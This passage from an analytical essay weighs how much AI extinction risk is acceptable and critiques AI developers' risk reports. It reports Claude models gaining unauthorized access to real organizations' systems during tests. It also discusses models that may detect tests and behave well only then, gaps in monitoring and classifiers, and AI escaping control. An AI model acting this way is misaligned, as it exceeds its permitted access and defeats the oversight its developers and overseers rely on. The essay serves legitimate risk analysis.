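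A harder decision is whether to build the technology at all. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) calculates the highest one-time extinction risk worth accepting if AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. This maximum depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

| | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rates unchanged | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
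| Death rates halved | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth can't justify a large gamble. But longer lives can justify one, because they are the same kind of benefit as the one at risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question and get far lower limits for cautious societies. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, they find a tolerable risk of about 0.28% if γ = 1.5 and about one in 87,000 if γ = 2. (The paper's text misprints the first figure as 0.0028%, but its table is correct.)

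Most of the difference comes from the value placed on being alive. Jones values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, in line with the $10 million figure. Working backward from Growiec and Prettner's results gives a value of about 430 times consumption when γ is 1.5, and about 47,000 times when it is 2. Hardly anyone values life that highly when making ordinary safety decisions, so Jones's figures better reflect how people trade money against their own risk of death. But Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and acknowledges that many people would disagree. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should choose a limit below Jones's.

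### A limit below nearly all the estimates

Every group's estimate in the table of yearly probabilities exceeds Russell's looser limit of one in 100 million a year under all three answers. The superforecasters' estimate is the lowest, at 4,900 times the limit. Dividing its odds by ten leaves it at 490 times the limit. Widening the range in both directions raises the average further above the limit.

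Pooling the estimates doesn't bring them within the limit either. For the five estimates pooled earlier, which ranged from 0.1% to 90%, the three rules gave results between 5% and 24.2%. To satisfy the limit, a pooled estimate for 2100 would have to be below about one in 1.35 million. All three results are far above that, so a decision-maker doesn't need to settle the argument about methods in this case.

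The exception is people who put the risk at effectively zero. In the 2022 tournament, the 5th percentile of nonzero estimates for 2100 was about one in a million, which converts to a yearly rate just above Russell's limit. So roughly one in 20 of the nonzero estimates was low enough to meet the limit, as were the seven zeros.

Some people who answer 0% are probably rounding down, and an estimate of 0.4% is still thousands of times over Russell's limit. LeCun's comparison of AI doom with a nuclear holocaust can also sound more reassuring than it is. If the chance of a nuclear holocaust by 2100 were 1%, and AI doom were 1,000 times less likely, the risk from AI would still be about 13 times the limit.

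Others believe the risk is smaller than one in a million. For such a skeptic who would put the risk at 5% if the argument for safety were flawed, the total risk meets the limit only if the chance of a flaw is below about one in 68,000.

A decision-maker who isn't sure the skeptics are right can't use their number alone. Suppose 999 experts put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at zero and one puts it at 1%. The arithmetic mean is one in 100,000, again about 13 times the limit, while the median is zero. The method of combining estimates would matter if experts were split this way, but surveys so far haven't shown such a split.

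### A limit inside the spread

Suppose a government will accept a 10% chance of extinction by 2100, or about 0.14% a year. This is within the range of Jones's break-even figures.

The pooling rule now determines the verdict. For the same five estimates, the arithmetic mean (24.2%) is above the limit, while the median (5%) and the geometric mean of odds (6.5%) are below it. The 2023 survey of AI researchers produces the same conflict, with a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%, although its question had no deadline. An official could use the median to justify proceeding or the mean to justify stopping, and either would be a respectable statistical method.

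Widening the uncertainty around an estimate changes the verdict only for some forecasters. If a forecaster at 5% considers odds ten times higher and ten times lower equally likely, the average probability becomes 17.5%. The same adjustment raises any estimate between about 2.4% and 10% above the 10% limit. It doesn't change the verdict for a forecaster at 0.1%, who stays below the limit, or for one at 25%, who was already above it.

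A fivefold safety margin, like the one NASA's researchers suggested for new technology under pressure, would require the calculated risk to be 2% or less. All three pooled figures are above that limit. The NASA data don't justify that factor for AI, so a government would need another reason to choose it.

To keep officials from picking whichever figure suits them, the government should choose the pooling rule before it collects the estimates, and say what evidence would justify excluding an estimate.

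When the estimated risk is close to the limit, a small disagreement about it can change the verdict. In Jones's simplest model, with γ = 1, if advanced AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the best choice is to run it for 40 years. The total risk is then about one in three, and consumption ends up 55 times as high. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best choice is to shut it down immediately. Jones made up both rates for illustration, and our uncertainty about the real one easily includes both.

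### A limit above most of the estimates

Some people would accept much more risk. If γ is close to 1 and AI doesn't lengthen lives, Jones's limit is 35%. The medians of all the surveyed groups and all three pooled figures for the five estimates are below that. The summit attendees' mean, 34%, is just below it. Of the estimates individuals gave in 2026, Williams's, Jurkovic's and Irving's are above the limit and Turner's is slightly below it.

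Pooling therefore matters little, but widening can still change the verdict. A forecaster at 25% who allows for odds ten times higher or lower moves to 40% and changes from acceptance to refusal. The same happens to anyone who starts between about 17.5% and 35%. If the limit were 57%, widening could never turn an estimate below 50% into a refusal, because it moves estimates toward 50% but not past it.

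The engineering lesson still matters under a permissive limit, because an estimate of 25% leaves a comfortable margin only if it already includes the chance of being badly wrong.

### When caution has costs too

A strict limit takes account of the danger of acting but not the danger of waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal." He finds that if only the interests of people who already exist are counted, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

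The trade can be expressed as a break-even rate. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths if all went well. Each year of delay then costs 30 million lives, so with 8 billion people at risk, it has to reduce the probability of extinction by

30 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points.

Someone who puts the total risk of AI catastrophe at 0.38% could justify a delay of about one year at most, while someone who puts it at 25% and expects safety research to remove one percentage point a year should support a long delay. The verdict depends on how fast delay makes AI safer as well as on p(doom), but surveys rarely include questions about that rate.

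This calculation gives no weight to future generations. Including them can raise or lower the limit so much that it is hardly more certain than the risk estimates it is used to judge. In one version of Jones's model, AI brings infinite consumption and γ is 3. If death rates stay the same, putting more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9%. If AI halves death rates, the same change raises it from 27% to 91%, because the many people who live later would all benefit from longer lives.

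AI might also reduce other threats to humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that waiting prolongs exposure to existing dangers but gives people more time to make the AI transition safe. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction and a safe superintelligence would end them. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each year lowers the risk of launching by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Russell's limit would still rule out a launch with a one-in-a-million risk, even though waiting ten more years could barely lower that risk and would add about 1 percentage point to the chance of extinction.

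Defenders of strict limits can reply that this describes a single well-chosen gamble, while companies keep making new ones. *How reasonable is taking extinction risk* likens repeated launches to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a prize. If each launch carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe over 100 launches is 63%. The essay makes an exception for cases where other extinction risks are serious enough, but Zamalloa-Chion writes that there is no looming threat "against which superintelligence is our only hope."

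A strict limit also protects people from someone else's risk tolerance. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or company heads to make the decision, and think such people are unusually willing to take risks. Jones notes that poor people may reasonably accept more risk than rich people for the sake of higher living standards, so no single value of γ represents everyone who would bear the consequences.

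These objections are convincing against applying a limit of one in 100 million without regard to the alternatives, but they don't show that the right limit is high. A high limit would be right only if the benefits were large, which nobody can yet demonstrate, and if delay did little to reduce the danger.

### Dividing the total

An aviation limit applies to one type of failure on one plane for one hour of flight. If a plane had 100 such failure types, each at the limit, its total risk would be one in 10 million per flight-hour. A p(doom), by contrast, covers every AI system anyone builds over a period that often runs until 2100.

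A developer's low risk estimate for one system can therefore be consistent with a high p(doom). If 1,000 systems each have an independent 0.01% chance of causing catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.5%. A regulator that set a limit of 0.01% per system would have accepted a total risk of nearly 10%, perhaps without meaning to.

Suppose instead that society accepts a total of 1% by 2100 and expects 200 dangerous systems. If their risks are equal and independent, each must satisfy

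1 − (1 − q)^200 ≤ 1%,

so q can be at most about one in 20,000. But if all 200 share the same hidden flaw, so that either all of them would cause catastrophe or none would, each could have a 1% risk without raising the total above 1%. To divide the total, the regulator needs to know how far the systems' failures would coincide, which is the same problem that shared assumptions create for experts' estimates.

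It also needs a forecast of how many systems people will build, and a way to give the most capable ones a larger share. Limits per event don't cap the total risk by themselves. US rules limit the collective risk to the public from a rocket to 1 in 10,000 per launch, according to Zamalloa-Chion, so 100 launches at the limit add up to 1 in 100. If launches increase tenfold, so does the total risk the rules permit.

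Dividing the risk within a single system is difficult too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers tend to judge dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons separately, and often omit or fail to explain how the risks add up. Four dangers that each meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 could together produce a risk of 4 in 10,000. Some industries let a reduction in one risk compensate for an increase in another, but it isn't clear how to do that when one danger is economic loss and another is extinction.

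Finally, someone has to divide the total acceptable risk among developers. In aviation, the FAA, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. If every AI developer chose its own limit, ten developers could each accept a 1% risk of catastrophe and expose the world to a risk of almost 10%. Most experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey thought that neither companies nor governments should set limits alone. An authority dividing the total would also have to reserve part of it for developers outside its control, since a catastrophe caused by one of them would affect everyone just as much.

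## Whether AI developers' own risk reports repeat the engineering error

To divide an acceptable total risk among AI systems, an authority would need a risk estimate for each one, and usually only the developer knows enough to make it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now publishes assessments of its own models every few months. These resemble NASA's assessments of the Shuttle much more closely than any survey of opinion does. In both cases, an organization under pressure from a launch schedule or from rivals analyzes a machine it built and uses the result to justify going ahead. The lesson about engineering overconfidence should therefore apply to these assessments if it applies anywhere in AI.

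AI developers sometimes slow down despite the pressure to move fast. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after a series of incidents this year. Anthropic also publishes a list of ways its analysis might be wrong, whereas NASA's managers simply gave 1 in 100,000 as the official figure.

### A low rating with weak support

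*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible." Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* kept the rating at "very low." In August the company raised it to "low," citing recent incidents in which its models had attacked other organizations' systems during tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

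These ratings concern misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* supports the rating with eight claims. One is that the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice, and a third is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it has.

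METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

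So the reviewers accepted the estimate but not the evidence for it. Their own reason for accepting it will weaken as models become more capable, whereas good evidence about safeguards might also have applied to the next model.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

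Jurkovic puts the risk by the end of 2030 at about 50% without a substantial slowdown, and Hubinger, an internal reviewer of the 2025 pilot, puts it at over 10% for the next decade. It is consistent to think that today's models are safe enough and that their successors probably won't be. A developer's low risk rating for its current models is therefore poor evidence against a high p(doom), even if the rating is correct.

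The absence of a catastrophe since July is also weak evidence about the risk. If the true risk over those months had been 1%, the chance of no catastrophe would still have been 99%.

### Scenarios that the reports missed

The clearest omission was in the February report's section on AI doing AI research. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported the section's conclusion. The argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. This omission closely resembles the gaps in the Reactor Safety Study. METR also found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that the public couldn't see.

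Other omissions came to light through accidents and errors. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to catch dangerous requests. In engineering terms, the classifiers were a backup that everyone had assumed was working. After finding the gap, Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

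A single cause can also weaken several arguments at once, as the tsunami did to Fukushima's generators. Anthropic offers four lines of evidence that its models have no severe, pervasive misalignment that it has missed. Taken separately, two of them support only "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely," but the company's overall verdict is "very unlikely." Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. For someone who started at 50%, four independent pieces of evidence of this strength would bring the probability down to

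odds = 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 ≈ 0.018,

or about 1.8%. Now suppose the models can tell when they are in a test and behave well only then. The company's alignment tests and its experience with earlier models might both become worthless as evidence. The other two lines alone would leave the probability at about 22%, twelve times as high.

Anthropic acknowledges this danger. It lists as limitations that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, that they may have stronger covert capabilities, that their abilities or behavior may change suddenly with scale, and that some misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Almost all of these would make the true risk higher than the calculated one. Because Anthropic gives its rating as a word, a reader can't tell whether it has already allowed for them. A reader who thinks it hasn't should raise the estimate as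 well as widen the range around it.

### Ranges that the public did not see

Anthropic's treatment of its own research speed looks more like the engineers' overly narrow ranges. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company crosses a threshold in its safety policy when it observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

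Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

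"Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately described the central estimate, but a gap of 0.03 means very little when the uncertainty is this large. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it concluded that Anthropic's report understated the acceleration and that the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

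By October, most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. According to Brinsa, the main benchmark analysis gave a figure of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 that covered only the uncertainty in the models' scores. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

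Accounts outside the report soon dropped its ranges. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, then said in an amended filing of November 10 that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models.

For misalignment there is no number to put a range around, and the words leave a lot of room. Suppose a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean between 1% and 10%, "unlikely" to mean between 10% and 30%, and "somewhat likely" to mean between 55% and 75%. A catastrophe from hidden, pervasive misalignment would need the misalignment, the covert ability to act on it and a failure of the safeguards. The lowest and highest results are

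0.01 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000,

0.10 × 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.0135, or about 1 in 74.

The second figure is 54 times the first and close to the Shuttle's record of one loss in 68 flights. Two people could accept all of Anthropic's argument and still disagree this much about the danger.

### What a quantitative model adds

Some researchers want developers to replace such words with calculations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) contains nine models of how attackers might use AI. Each breaks an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques. Experts then estimate how an AI system with a given score on standard tests would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm they do.

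The following invented example shows how such a model works. It concerns gangs that break into companies' networks, lock their files and demand money.

| Input | Without AI | With AI, best guess | 90% range for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 150 | 1 to 2.25 times |
| Attacks per gang per year | 20 | 40 | 1 to 4 times |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% | 1 to 2.25 times |
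| Chance of spreading through it | 50% | 50% | No change |
| Chance of locking the files | 50% | 50% | No change |
| Loss per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million | No change |

Without AI, the gangs make 2,000 attacks a year and 5% succeed, for a total loss of $200 million. With AI, they make 6,000 attacks and 7.5% succeed, which raises the loss to $900 million.

Monte Carlo simulation produces a range by drawing random values for the uncertain inputs and multiplying them, thousands of times, much as Bates did with survey answers. If the inputs vary independently and their ranges are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results lie between about $370 million and $2.2 billion.

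That range depends heavily on the assumption that the three inputs vary independently. An AI system that proves better than expected at breaking into networks may also attract more gangs and let each gang attack more often. If all three inputs always rise and fall together, the range widens to between $200 million and about $4 billion. An analyst who sampled them separately would then publish too narrow a range, even if every expert's range was right.

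The model also omits several factors that could change the total. The gangs may invent a technique that isn't in the catalog, or attack software that thousands of companies share and cause one enormous loss. Either would raise the total. Defenders may use AI too, which would lower it. Models of misuse also don't cover the possibility that an AI system will escape its developer's control, so even nine excellent models would leave the most feared risks without a probability estimate.

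Still, critics can see exactly which assumptions to dispute. If they doubt that attacks per gang will double, they can change that input, and the best guess falls from $900 million to $450 million. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* defends the method on these grounds, and notes that nuclear power and other dangerous industries also moved over time from describing risks in words to estimating them in numbers. Analysts can also compare the predicted losses with companies' actual losses, although it would be hard to tell how much of any increase was due to AI.

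### Where the comparison with engineering fails

By the end of the Shuttle program, risk assessments could draw on more than 100 flights, but an AI developer replaces its best model every few months. Anthropic's August report covered two unreleased models more capable than any it had sold, and staff were already using one of them heavily. The company's experience with older models applies to these two to some extent, but nobody knows how much.

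A record of successful launches would be weak evidence anyway. Suppose a developer has released ten models, all equally risky, without a catastrophe. At the usual 95% confidence level, this rules out only risks above about 26% per model, since

(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Tests of dangerous abilities don't fill the gap as well as they once did. Models score too high on Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability for the tests to distinguish between them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. This is another reason not to simply copy NASA's margin ratios.

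AI developers' risk reports also differ from engineering estimates because nobody can check a verdict such as "low." The Wiggins estimate for the Shuttle was bad, but it was specific enough for the Shuttle's record to provide evidence against it. Cotra writes that AI companies' safety claims are currently too high-level and imprecise for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove. In this respect the AI reports are worse than the engineering ones, since evidence can at least show that an engineer's range was too narrow.

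Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. This is also a departure from engineering, where no one had to decide how much weight to give a review by the system being assessed.

### What developers could do now

None of these differences prevents developers from borrowing some of engineering's habits.

Outside review already happens on a small scale. Besides its work on Anthropic's reports, METR ran a pilot in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot. But reviewers mostly depend on a developer's goodwill. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't.

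Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives them. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from such work. The point about authority seems right, since a reviewer who can only publish an opinion can't stop a release. The point about independence is harder to judge. METR has published several conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, but friendly reviewers might still stop short of the harshest ones.

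If developers recorded predictions before a release, outsiders could test their judgment without waiting for a catastrophe. The predictions should concern events within a few months that would reveal a mistake in the risk report, such as outside testers getting past a safeguard or a model reaching the internet without permission. Suppose a developer gives each of 20 independent events a 5% chance. If five happen, the developer was almost certainly overconfident, because well-calibrated 5% estimates would produce five or more only about 0.3% of the time. A bad score would be a reason to distrust the developer's claim that the risk of catastrophe is "low," though a good score wouldn't prove the claim right.

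Near misses are the closest thing AI has to an accident record, but they are hard to count. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of about 141,000 test transcripts, which found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The search missed some transcripts, and staff found a fourth case in August while collecting material for METR. All four happened in tests from the same outside partner, where Claude had been told it had no internet access but a setup error had connected it.

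Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, found the same four cases and found no others as serious. Biologists use two searches like these to estimate how many animals they have missed. If the first search finds 3, the second finds 4, and 3 appear in both, the estimated total is

3 × 4 / 3 = 4.

This suggests that the searches missed no incidents, but the numbers are tiny, and the formula assumes that the searches were independent. Both relied on AI to find incidents, so both may have missed the same kind of incident. People should check a random sample of the transcripts that neither search flagged.

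A count of incidents also has to affect the risk estimate. Anthropic raised its risk rating after the incidents, whereas NASA knew about the dangers from O-rings and foam but kept underestimating them.

Developers could also state a margin in advance. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 around an estimate of 2 means that the speed-up could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 either way. A company that wanted to act before the true figure reached 2 would therefore have to act when its estimate reached

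2 / 1.5 ≈ 1.3.

Under that rule, an estimate of 1.97 would have triggered the company's precautions long before anyone argued about whether it was really 2. But the company would sometimes act too early, perhaps at considerable expense.

### The objections of cost and confidentiality

Thorough review takes time. Anthropic says it used a quick search at first because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents soon. METR studied research speed from August 12 to October 29, and published its conclusions about the July models almost four months after the date they referred to. If a developer agreed to delay every model that long for review, it could fall behind rivals that didn't. Reviewers who worked inside the company continuously would need less time because they wouldn't have to start again with each model, and Anthropic has committed to letting outside evaluators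 do this.

Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. In its pilot, Anthropic (2025) said it redacted text that could help people misuse AI, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying the evidence could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

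Anthropic's reason for redacting is partly about safety, since faster rivals could increase the danger. But redaction also suits the company commercially, and outsiders can't tell which motive explains a given redaction. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that evaluators will never be able to publish everything, but wants them to share enough for other scientists to form their own views.

Developers could do some of what engineers would ask for without revealing sensitive information. A developer could give a reviewer its predictions before a release and publish the results later, leaving out the few sensitive ones. It could also publish a range without the data behind it. Anthropic could have told the public in August that its speed-up plausibly exceeded a factor of two, as it wrote in private, without telling rivals how to achieve it.
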